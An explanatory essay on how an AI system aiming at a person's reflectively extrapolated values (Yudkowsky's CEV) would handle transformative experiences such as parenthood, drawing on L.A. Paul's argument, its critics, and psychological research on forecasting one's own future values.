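# Transformative experience and predicting what a person would value after reflection

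## What are extrapolated values and transformative experiences?

Extrapolation means working out what a person would value after specified changes, such as learning more or reflecting for longer. A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and changes what she cares about. Writers on artificial intelligence took up extrapolation as a possible goal for very capable machines. Such a machine would serve what people would want on reflection, which can differ from what they ask for. Philosophers took up transformative experience by asking how anyone can decide sensibly about parenthood, emigration or religious conversion. The two subjects overlap when the reflection that a machine has to model would include a transformative experience.

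Suppose Nora is deciding whether to have a child. She likes her life and feels no strong pull either way. She asks the AI system that handles much of her planning to go by what she would want after full reflection, rather than what she says this week. To predict that, the system has to settle whether the Nora who has fully reflected has also raised a child. If she has, she may hold values that the present Nora does not share and cannot quite imagine. If she hasn't, she is missing something about parenthood that might matter a good deal, however long she has spent thinking.

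### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal to give a superintelligent machine, Yudkowsky (2004) explains extrapolation with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his literal request, but Yudkowsky does not think it would help him, and he explains why in four ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box. He would later wish he had chosen box B, whereas he would be content if he had chosen B to begin with. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. And he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A.

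The four explanations agree because so little about Fred has to change. He only has to learn where the diamond is, and he still wants it once he knows. Nora's case may be different. She might be equally content with or without a child, and then asking which choice she would regret doesn't favor either one. There is also no obvious equivalent of the diamond in her case, something she wants now and will still want whichever way she chooses.

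Yudkowsky then makes Fred's problem much harder. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question for him is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer it, he would need to learn many facts and whole disciplines unknown to his people, acquire new skills, face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Even a successful crash course would take years, and Freds who lived through different versions of those years would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky leaves open whether today's Fred would recognise any of these later Freds, who would have rejected so much of what the islanders believe. Fred's present wishes are still relevant, since he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip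 or a solar system is.

Someone has to specify how to get from the actual Fred to the educated one. Yudkowsky notes that a person's volition can't be read directly, so an AI would take what it knows about Fred's mind, do "something complicated" with it, and produce an interpretation of what Fred wants. He calls the complicated part the dynamic. A more descriptive name is the idealization procedure, meaning the particular set of changes a person goes through in the extrapolation, including their order and end point. A programmer could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the output Fred's extrapolated volition, so the label doesn't guarantee anything about the procedure behind it.

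### The clauses of CEV that apply to one person

The 2004 essay proposes that an AI should act on humankind's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they want to be, subject to several further conditions. Some of those further conditions deal with combining many people's wishes, for example by giving weight to the points on which their extrapolated wishes agree. Four of the proposal's conditions would still apply to a machine that served only Nora.

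The clause "knew more" applies to the two boxes. Fred keeps his aim but loses a false belief about how to achieve it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, describes this direction of extrapolation as better knowledge of declarative facts and expected outcomes. Nora lacks many facts of this kind, such as what childcare costs, how much sleep new parents lose, and how often couples separate. It is much less clear whether the clause also covers knowing what it is like to be a parent. This matters because a procedure that supplies this knowledge may have to model her going through the experience, and the experience may change her in other ways.

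"Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought she would see and prefer an elegant method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking better, with more neurons or more computing power. He adds that the less of the result a person could understand, the more distant it is from her, and he sketches rough measures of this distance and of how unpredictable or self-contradictory an extrapolated wish is.

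The procedure begins to alter motives with the phrase "were more the people we wished we were." In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up this reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The extrapolation predicts that this wish will deepen over the years, even after Fred stops believing in celestial beings. When the procedure reduces his hatred, the resulting Fred is horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

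Fred's own wish to be rid of his hatred is what justifies changing it, so the justification is only as strong as that wish is clear. Yudkowsky recognizes that a person who is unsure what kind of person she would like to be may carry that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of other decisions. Nora is in this position if she is partly deciding whether to become someone who puts a child before everything else. The Arbital version, which includes greater self-knowledge and some increase in self-control among its directions of extrapolation, acknowledges a related problem. More self-control means that some parts of a person have more control over others, and somebody has to determine which parts should be in charge.

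The last of the four clauses, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", means that the procedure counts only the desires and traits that the person would want it to count. In Yudkowsky's order of evaluation, the machine checks whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out what the extrapolated Fred wants. Nora could use the clause to exclude her dread of her mother's disapproval. She could also use it to exclude, or to insist on including, any attachment that she would form only by living with a baby, and the clause gives no reason to prefer either choice.

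Moral philosophers have a closely related idea called the ideal advisor, a fully informed version of a person. On this view, what the advisor would want for the person's actual self determines what is good for her.

### Two ways an experience can change someone

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine having one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done so are delighted with their new lives but cannot explain them to a human. Paul holds that many ordinary life choices share this structure. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) distinguishes the two changes that the story combines.

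An experience is epistemically transformative when someone learns what it is like by having it and could not have learned this any other way. Paul's low-stakes example is durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia. Some people have compared eating it to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer, and others call it the king of fruits. A traveller in Thailand who has never tried durian cannot learn from either description how it will taste to her, so she cannot choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking which taste she prefers. She can find out by taking one bite, which will leave the rest of her life unchanged.

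An experience is personally transformative when it changes a person's core preferences, her aims or her sense of who she is. Cases that involve no new kind of experience are harder to find. Chang's *Transformative Choices* helps by distinguishing transformations caused by an event after a choice from those caused by the choice itself. Suppose a lawyer has spent ten years dividing her time between corporate clients and tenants facing eviction, and knows both kinds of work thoroughly. She resolves that the tenants are what her career is for, and gives up the rest. Her aims have changed without her first learning anything from an unfamiliar sensation or way of living. A sceptic could reply that wholehearted commitment has a feel of its own, which she had to discover. Personal change without epistemic change may be rare for that reason. Psychologists have not settled whether the epistemic change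 has to come first or the two can happen in parallel, according to Crockett's (2026) encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience*.

A transformative experience in the full sense involves both changes, and Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. In Paul's account, the parent finds out what the bond with this child is like, which gives her a new ability to imagine situations that involve it. Imagining them teaches her more about the experience, and some of what she learns can change her values and preferences. She is strictly speaking still the same person, with the same body and biography, but she has become a different self.

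This does not happen to everyone. Paul allows that some parents get roughly what they expected. Others find that the mix of joy and difficulty does not suit them, and others are surprised by parenthood but are changed so much that they welcome it. Pereira (2025) concludes in *Transformative Experiences* that no event is guaranteed to transform everyone who goes through it; war leaves some soldiers kinder and others more callous. The change can also be gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a long love affair that begins with a smile and a coffee. No single step transforms either partner, but after decades they have a bond that neither could have imagined at the start. A system that extrapolates someone's values therefore has to predict how an event would change that particular person, and cannot rely on a list of transformative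 events such as parenthood or marriage.

### Where the concept came from

The epistemic half comes from the philosophy of mind. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it, rather than knowledge of a fact. If he was right, a procedure that reads "knew more" as adding facts would leave this kind of knowledge out. The personal half comes from work on the limits of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Her large cases are decisions that a person knows to be irrevocable and likely to change her beliefs and desires, and in which the rejected option lingers in her life afterwards. She must make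 such a decision from inside "the prison of his present rationality base". Ullmann-Margalit (2006) returned to the theme in *Big Decisions*. Other moral philosophers had also remarked on such effects, but Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, credits Paul's 2014 book with first combining the two halves and arguing that the combination creates its own decision problem.

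### Predicting and choosing

A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who was reluctant to become a father. His friends had grown dull once they were parents, and he feared turning into the same "boring type". He eventually had a child, became as boring as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who is asking it and on whose behalf anyone would answer. The man had correctly predicted how his personality would change, so he did not make the kind of factual mistake that Fred made about the boxes, but his prediction did not settle whether he should have a child.

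A conditional prediction is a factual claim of the form "if this person went through this process, she would value that". Suppose that if Nora spent ten years reading about parenthood, talking to parents and thinking, without having a child, she would prize her independence and decide against children. Suppose also that if she raised a child for ten years and then thought just as hard, she would regard a childless life as a serious loss. Both predictions can be true because they are about different processes. Each is true or false even if Nora never goes through the process, just as there is a fact about whether a bridge would hold under a load that nobody will ever put on it. The facts may be very hard to discover, and where chance plays a part, the most accurate prediction may be a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

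Nora asked for what she would want after full reflection. The system cannot turn that request into a conditional prediction until something determines which process counts as full reflection, and it is not obvious that any fact about Nora does so. The clause that lets people say how they wish to be extrapolated still leaves the system to decide which Nora to consult, the present one or one who has already changed, and how to interpret her answer. Yudkowsky accepts that "[t]he decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He says programmers must supply a first definition of volition before a machine can search for a better one. He did not know whether different first definitions would converge or would settle into different end states, each the best by its own standard.

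Even so, the choice of process is not arbitrary. No one would call it reflection if a procedure gave Nora false statistics or drugged her until she agreed. It is much less clear whether the standards that rule out those procedures also settle the choice between ten years of reading about children and ten years of raising one.

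## Can anyone know beforehand what a transformative experience will be worth to a person?

Before a system can compare the Nora who has spent ten years reading about children with the Nora who has spent ten years raising one, it needs some idea of how much each would value her life. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that the present Nora cannot form even a rough idea of how much she would value life with a child. This argument is about people making their own decisions, but the replies to Paul provide much of what is needed to answer whether it also applies to someone predicting Nora's values from outside.

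### The argument from unknowable value

Paul challenges a familiar way of making decisions. For example, a couple with enough money and good health imagine life with a child and life without one, and choose whichever they think they would rather live. Decision theory formalizes this as a calculation. For each choice, the couple list the possible outcomes, multiply each outcome's value by its probability, and add up the results. The total is the choice's expected value, and the rational choice is the one with the highest expected value. Paul would accept approximate numbers in this calculation.

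1. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own before she has one.
2. The subjective value of having a child depends on what it is like, including the emotions, beliefs and desires that the experience would cause.
3. A person without children therefore cannot assign a subjective value to having one, even approximately.
4. Choosing by expected value requires at least an approximate value for every relevant outcome.
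5. So she cannot compute the expected value of having a child, and she cannot rationally choose for or against it on the basis of what it would be like.

The conclusion also applies to people who decide against children because they expect to dislike parenthood. Someone may correctly guess what parenthood will be worth to them, but Paul regards that as luck. A person can still choose rationally on other grounds, such as needing an heir or more help on the farm, without imagining what parenthood is like.

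Paul supports the first step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has lived since birth in a room without colour. She has learned every scientific fact about light, eyes and brains from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but Paul needs only the claim that Mary could not have learned this in her room. Paul adds that because Mary does not know how red will look to her, she does not know whether seeing it will delight or terrify her, or how intensely, and so she cannot put a value on leaving. Paul thinks Nora is in the same position. Holding her own newborn would be unlike anything she has done, and pregnancy and birth bring hormonal changes that babysitting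 does not.

In Paul's vampire story, the experience also changes the person's preferences. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) quotes passages in which Paul considers what could go wrong after the bite. Vampire society frowns on drinking human blood. A new vampire might find chicken blood disgusting but have to live on it, while resisting a constant urge to attack people. Someone deciding whether to be bitten cannot rule this out from her present tastes, because the bite would alter them. Her vampire friends' enthusiasm is hard to interpret for the same reason. One neighbour was a vegetarian and practised Buddhism until somebody bit her against her will. She now loves being a vampire, but it is unclear whether her earlier self would have been happy with the change.

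A table shows where the gap is. Suppose, for illustration, that Nora has a 0.8 chance of having a child if she tries, and that she rates possible lives from 0 to 100, where any life above 0 is worth having.

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Subjective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try for a child | Has a child | 0.8 | |
| Try for a child | Has no child | 0.2 | 50 |
| Do not try | Has no child | 1.0 | 60 |

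Not trying has an expected value of 60. Trying has an expected value of 0.8*v* + 10, where *v* is the number missing from the first row, so trying is the better choice only if *v* is above 62.5. If Paul is right, Nora has no rational basis for judging whether *v* is above or below 62.5.

Nora can estimate some things about having a child, such as the cost of childcare, but Paul thinks that the value of what parenthood is like might be so high or so low that it outweighs them. Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help either. Under maximin, for example, a cautious person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but Nora cannot apply this rule without knowing how bad the worst outcome would be.

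The table also treats values as real quantities in Nora's mind, which she consults before choosing. Villiger lists this among the assumptions behind Paul's argument in a survey, and notes that economists commonly do without it. On their approach, Nora's decision is rational as long as her preferences satisfy certain formal axioms. This may show that her choice can be rational, but it doesn't help her find out whether she would like being a parent, or help a system predict the answer.

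### Similar experiences and known components

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, rejects the first step on the basis of her own life. She sometimes felt parental toward her sister, who is seven years younger, and she had come to love a baby she watched a close friend raise. When she had a child, loving it felt much as she had imagined. Harman also distinguishes two things people can mean when they say they don't know what parenthood will be like. Nora does not know whether her baby would sleep well or whether she would suffer postpartum depression, but this is ordinary uncertainty about which outcome will occur, and it can be handled with probabilities. Paul needs the stronger claim that Nora cannot know what any of these outcomes would be like, which is hard to believe of someone who has already been through a depression.

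In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy divides parenthood into parts such as caring for someone, meeting their needs, playing with them and being angry with them. Most adults have done these things with somebody. Krishnamurthy compares them to a version of Mary who grew up in a pink room and so has a fair idea of what red will be like. She adds that a fair idea is enough for a rational decision, because calculating expected value requires only an estimate of each outcome's value.

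Paul holds that other people's children are too different from one's own to teach a person much. But as Krishnamurthy points out, every experience differs from all earlier ones, even eating chocolate ice cream in today's weather, so difference alone cannot prevent someone from projecting from past experiences to a new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also replied to Harman that her earlier experiences may have been so similar to parenthood that becoming a parent did not transform her. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the first step considerably, because someone now has to find out how close each person's past experience comes to parenthood, and Nora may turn out to be like Harman. Paul's claim is safest where nothing in a person's life comes close to the new experience, as when someone gains sight or hearing for the first time.

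Even if Nora cannot know what parenthood is like, its value to her may still be predictable. In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin (2015) argues that what an experience is like for someone depends on what she is like and on features of the experience that anyone can describe. His example is a supertaster, a person with unusually numerous and sensitive taste buds, who is about to try Vegemite. Anyone who knows that she is a supertaster and that Vegemite is salty can predict that she will probably dislike it, without knowing how it will taste to her. Sharadin calls such generalisations linking principles. For parenthood, he cites research that connects depression in parents with emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and those disorders with greater stress and lower well-being in the parents. He thinks that similar principles can predict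 how an experience will change someone, because most changes have limits. For example, adopting a puppy may make a selfish man less selfish, but it won't make him an altruist.

Sharadin claims only that linking principles can reveal whether an experience is likely to be good or bad. He thinks this is enough because, if the unknown value outweighs everything else, its sign determines the choice. The sign is not enough in Nora's table, where lives worth 20 and 90 both count as good but she should try for a child only if *v* is above 62.5. She could move the zero point so that "good" meant better than staying childless, but the principles would then have to compare the two lives, and a link between depression and stress does not do that on its own.

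Other philosophers attribute the difficulty to people's limited ability to imagine, which is a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kind holds that someone with a good enough imagination can start from the experience of babysitting and scale it up by stages to parenthood. Arpaly is more pessimistic, because some details never occur to people. Few have considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. People can also be overconfident, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative because they think they can already imagine depression.

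On both views, Nora's ignorance is a practical limitation that she might in principle overcome, but the two views suggest different remedies. If Arpaly is right about overconfidence, the vividness of the life Nora has imagined is little evidence that it is accurate, and she would do well to check it against what parents say.

### The mystery box

Testimony can also give someone evidence that they would value an experience without telling them what it is like. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary reads about a free funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an experience they have almost certainly never had before. Several thousand visitors have all said that they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. Harman makes the same point with two boxes. Everyone who opens the first is glad of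 it and seems to lead a more fulfilling life, while everyone who opens the second reports a horrible experience and seems lastingly less happy. Someone who has opened neither can still choose well between them.

People can sometimes know whether an experience would be good or bad without knowing what it is like. For example, people who have never been tortured know that they would hate it. Behaviour can also be evidence. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog racing in and out of the sea after a tennis ball. Anyone watching can tell that the dog is enjoying itself, though no human knows what its experience is like.

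These cases show that step three does not follow from the first two. Paul has agreed, in correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, that it can be rational to accept testimony about value in a case like the Mystery Closet. The disagreement is over experiences that people value very differently. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each result a probability of 0.5. Nora could do the same with parenthood. Suppose that six in ten people like her would rate life with a child at 90 and the other four would rate it at 30. Her estimate of *v* is then 66, and trying for a child has the higher expected value, at 62.8 against 60 for not trying. If the split is even, *v* falls to 60 and the expected value of trying falls to 58, which is lower than that of not trying.

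Nora's decision would then depend on whether the proportion is five or six in ten, and she is unlikely to learn this from friends. Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence about parenthood is often sparse and messy. They compare it to an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and an onlooker has to estimate the probability that the next object will also be toothpaste. The onlooker may be familiar with everything in the bag and still have no good way to estimate that probability. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with parenthood comes from poor evidence, which is a familiar problem, and that epistemic transformation adds nothing to it.

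An argument by Moss, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives transformation a larger role. Suppose half of the people who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who plans to decline one, or who hasn't decided, does not know that her own chance of finding the experience miraculous is 50 per cent, because she can't rule out belonging to a group for which the figure is different. Moss calls such a group an alternative reference class. With a transformative experience, it may be far from obvious which of a person's traits put her in such a class, so she could hear a great deal of testimony and still not know the odds.

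This is a good defence of the claim that Nora doesn't *know* how likely she is to value parenthood, but it is less clear that she needs to know. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, points out that calculating expected value requires only degrees of belief that the evidence supports. Nora could start from the overall rate and revise it whenever she learned that people like her differ from the average. Moss's argument is more damaging if rational choice has to rest on knowledge. It also raises a serious practical worry when a small error in the rate would reverse the decision, as it would in Nora's case.

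Testimony may be no help to some people. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, conclude that Paul's problem arises only for one type of agent. Villiger's survey uses the label "texture fetishists" for people who care so much about how an experience feels that they cannot decide on other grounds. Bykvist's distinction between two readings of subjective value helps explain why testimony would not help them. On the first, a life has value for Nora if she would care about it because of how it feels. She then has to predict only her own response, and testimony can help with that. On the second, the feel of an experience contributes value in its own right, regardless of how she would respond to it, so she could hardly judge the value without knowing the feel. Bykvist finds this second view odd even for wine, since nobody thinks that the best bottle is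 the one with the most intense acidity, sweetness and tannins. Nora mainly wants to know whether she would be glad to have a child, so the first reading seems to fit her better.

### Authentic choice and choosing for discovery

Paul replies that someone who relies on testimony is no longer choosing in the way that matters for decisions like this. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the evidence indicates she would be better off without one. Anne has always expected to be miserable as a parent, but has a child because the evidence indicates it would benefit her. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because each woman ignores her own view of what her life would be like. In Paul's terms, they lack authenticity. Villiger explains that an authentic choice in this sense requires a person to assess an outcome by imagining herself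 living it. Even if she miraculously knew its value without imagining it, her choice would not be authentic.

Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in Anne's behaviour. She has learned something about whether parenthood would satisfy her own preferences, and she has changed her mind. They think Paul conflates two ways of deliberating in the first person, imagining an experience from the inside and aiming to satisfy one's own desires, and that only the second has anything to do with authenticity. This seems right about the Mystery Closet, where nobody would accuse a visitor of inauthenticity for trusting earlier visitors. Parenthood is less clear, because many people would feel that following the statistics meant handing over a decision that was theirs to make. But that is an objection to how Nora decides, and it gives no reason to think that the value of a life with a child is unknowable.

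Paul proposes that people make such choices for the sake of discovery. Nora can tell whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like and how it would change her, even though she cannot tell whether it would be good for her. *Choosing to be changed*, an essay on the proposal, quotes Paul on parenthood: "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". Nora would value the discovery itself, whether the experience turns out well or badly, and weigh that value against carrying on as she is.

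As Bykvist says, this is sensible advice about durian because little else is at stake. He finds it unconvincing for larger choices. Someone who said she became a parent to find out how it felt would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed.

Villiger reports that the proposal has found little support, partly because Paul's own argument seems to count against it. If the unknown value of living as a parent can outweigh every other consideration, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in what discovering feels like, Nora cannot know it in advance. If it lies in something else, such as a wider range of experience, Paul has to explain why it can settle her choice when other values of that kind cannot. The proposal also doesn't help someone choosing between parenthood and, say, a religious order, since she would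 make a discovery either way. Bykvist and Stefánsson add that it doesn't work for the only type of agent who has the problem.

*Choosing to be changed* argues that a person can instead decide based on their existing commitments. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She cannot know what it would be like or how it would change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a reason to go. She can also offer this reason to the people her decision affects, who may not be impressed by her curiosity.

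Both the wish to discover and commitments like Julia's exist before a person chooses. A system could learn about Nora's wish and commitments by asking her, but it could not learn from them what she would value after ten years of raising a child.

### When somebody else makes the prediction

A system that extrapolates Nora's values does not have to imagine her future from the inside, as Paul thinks an authentic chooser must. It could predict that Nora would value having a child without being able to predict how much. It could also predict the amount correctly without understanding, as a parent does, why a child is worth valuing.

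Paul's argument does little to undermine a prediction that Nora would value having a child. In the Mystery Closet, dog and supertaster examples, an observer can judge whether an experience is good or bad for someone without having had it. Harman describes Cecile, who finds it very hard to imagine being a parent. A trusted advisor tells her that the vast majority of people with her personality type and in her situation have richer lives because they became parents. If this is true and Cecile has good reason to trust the advisor, she can come to know it. The advisor needs good evidence about people like Cecile but doesn't need to have children.

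The amount is harder to predict. Paul argues that a label such as "delicious" does not convey how intense a taste will be, and that a person needs experience to know this. But two of Paul's remarks suggest that an outsider could sometimes do better. Paul concedes in a footnote that Jackson's original Mary, who has a complete science, might know which brain states seeing red would cause, and so arguably which beliefs and desires it would cause. Paul sets this aside because ordinary people have no such knowledge. Paul also allows that a person could use decision theory after all if her perfect physical duplicate had a child and told her what values to assign. She would probably still not know what having a child is like. Paul dismisses such scenarios as irrelevant science fiction, which is fair when the topic is how people actually decide about children. The scenarios are much more relevant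 to extrapolation, because one way to extrapolate Nora's values is to build a model of her, take the model through the experience, and see what it values afterwards.

Any real model would fall well short of a duplicate, and its designers would have to deal with messy evidence and uncertainty about which group of people to compare someone with. Paul suspects that better data will help only up to a point, because a person cannot tell whether she is among those who would benefit without a kind of self-knowledge that she cannot have before a transformative experience. This limit probably does not apply to an observer. Sharadin sees no relevant difference between predicting one's own reaction and predicting someone else's, and an observer who has followed many people like Nora into parenthood may know things about her prospects that she does not. The accuracy of such predictions is an empirical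 question. The observer also has to put both lives on one scale. A mother who rates her life at 90 is using preferences that she may have acquired by becoming a mother, so her 90 may not be comparable with Nora's 60.

Paul's argument is most persuasive as a claim about understanding why a child is worth valuing. If the story of Mary is right, no statistics or testimony could give Nora a parent's understanding of this, and even a duplicate of herself probably couldn't. Even if the system filled the empty cell with the correct figure, 66, Nora would be like a visitor outside the Mystery Closet, with a good reason to go in but little idea of what she would find to value there. She could check how well the system had predicted other people's lives, but she could not judge whether life as a parent was worth 66 by imagining it.

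## How accurately can a person's later values be predicted?

Psychologists have mostly tested people's forecasts of their own lives, and many of the tests measure happiness rather than values. A system could correctly predict that Nora would be happy as a mother and still be wrong about how much she would care about her career or her friends.

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, a paper on how well people predict their moods, distinguishes absolute accuracy from relative accuracy. Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast is to the later rating, so someone who expects 80 out of 100 and reports 60 has overestimated by 20 points. Relative accuracy is the extent to which higher forecasts go with higher ratings. Nora needs absolute accuracy because, in the earlier example, her choice depended on whether her figure was above 62.5. If a system ranked future parents perfectly but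 placed all of them ten points too high, it would predict 68 for Nora when her true figure was 58, and so give her the wrong answer.

### Predicting one's own change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. Some participants then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they thought they would in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the change 30-year-olds predicted with the change 40-year-olds remembered, since both cover ages 30 to 40. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but persisted among people over 50, and it was wider for values than for personality traits, which the researchers studied the same way in 7,519 other people. They call this the end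 of history illusion because people seem to think they have only now finished changing.

In a smaller experiment with 170 people, the illusion appeared to affect spending. Some participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform in the coming week.

The British Psychological Society objected that the researchers had not followed anyone over time to measure how much they really changed. The comparison relies on older people's memories, and they may have exaggerated the change. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The two tests agreed at 0.52, where 1 means identical scores. In the researchers' own sample, current personality agreed with remembered personality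 at 0.51 and with predicted personality at 0.65. People therefore seem to remember past change about accurately but predict too little future change, although the Americans had filled in a different questionnaire. The team did not make the same check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more serious problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a psychological statistics blog, explains with an example that can be adapted to Nora. Suppose she rates success at 5 on a nine-point scale and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7. Her best single guess is 5, so she appears to predict no change, although she is certain that her rating will move by two points. If *D* is the change in a rating, the researchers measured |E(*D*)|, the size of the average change expected, for the people making predictions. For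 the people remembering, they measured E(|*D*|), the average size of the change. The first quantity can never be larger than the second, and it is smaller whenever the change could go either way. People who judged the odds perfectly could therefore still appear to suffer from the illusion. According to the post, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data sets that allowed it, and the effect largely disappeared.

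One of the original surveys avoids this problem. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people directly either how much they had changed "as a person" over the past ten years or how much they would change over the next ten. Someone who expects to change without knowing in which direction can answer that she will change a lot. Those asked about the future still expected less change than the others remembered. This is better evidence for the illusion, but it concerns change in general and again relies on memory.

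Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, surveyed 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and 203 final-year students twice, four months apart, before and after graduation. Participants rated their values and personality, predicted their future ratings, and rated themselves again in the second survey. Across all the measures, they changed more than they had predicted, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered less change than had taken place.

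Some of that extra change may be noise. If someone rates tradition at 6 in May and 7 in September for no particular reason, the difference counts as change, and she could not have predicted it. The only measure that did not fit the pattern, a ten-item personality test, was also more repeatable than the five-item test the researchers used alongside it. Its scores correlated at 0.92 over two weeks, compared with 0.80 for the five-item test.

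Noise is less likely to explain the direction of people's errors. On average, participants expected larger rises in their traits and in the importance of their values than they experienced, and a separate group of people had judged nearly all such rises desirable. In the year-long study, students whose personality scores fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale had predicted a rise of about 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of about 8. Grouping students by outcome exaggerates this contrast, because anyone who has an unusually bad year ends up among the decliners. But the overall excess of optimism does not depend on the grouping. If Nora is typical, her forecast will tend to leave out changes that she would now dislike. The man who correctly foresaw that fatherhood would make him boring may have been unusual.

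### The forecast that nothing will change

Two teams used the same long-running American survey to test whether the end of history illusion applies to life satisfaction, and reached opposite conclusions. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, studied 2,390 adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three waves, about nine years apart. In the second wave, the participants also predicted their rating ten years later. Average satisfaction barely changed between waves, but younger and middle-aged people expected theirs to rise and older people expected theirs to fall. Harris and Busseri conclude that most people were either accurate or anticipated too much change. In their data, however, 38 per cent anticipated the right amount, 26 per cent too much and 36 per cent too little, so most people were also either accurate or anticipated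 too little.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that a stable average can conceal a lot of individual change, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper stays much the same while each lift goes up and down. When they compared each person's predicted and actual change, they found that people underestimated the change by about 0.15 points on average, a small error on a scale from 0 to 10. Ellenberg's objection applies here too, because the analysis again compares a single best guess with the size of the change that followed.

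Harris and Busseri report that people's forecasts of their future satisfaction correlated at 0.36 with the ratings they gave about nine years later, while their satisfaction at the time of the forecast correlated at 0.52. A system that could use only one answer from each person would therefore rank people's future satisfaction more accurately from their current satisfaction than from their forecasts. The same may not be true of values, but the finding suggests a minimum standard. Before anyone relies on a system to predict Nora's later values, its designers should show that it does better than assuming her values won't change.

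Data on how people usually change could help a system meet that standard. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panel surveys covering 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Over the lifespan, average personality traits changed about as much as characteristics such as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. A separate sample of 887 Americans rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else. They were judging people in general, so flattering beliefs about themselves cannot fully explain the mistake. A system could use the panel data to correct this mistake, but a population average gives little indication of whether Nora will follow the trend.

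### Imagining life with an illness

Healthy people usually expect a chronic illness to make them much less happy than patients report being. In the first of five studies in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 639 people, nearly all students, to imagine that a doctor had just diagnosed them with a serious condition. Participants then predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be after living with it for a year.

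Some participants read a description of kidney disease and the dialysis it requires. Others read the same description and also learned that ten people who had lived with the disease for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. A third group learned only that people with an unnamed condition gave this rating. Participants who read only the description expected to be the least happy. Those who had both kinds of information expected to be happier, and those who had only the patients' average expected to be the happiest, though their predictions were still significantly below 6.5.

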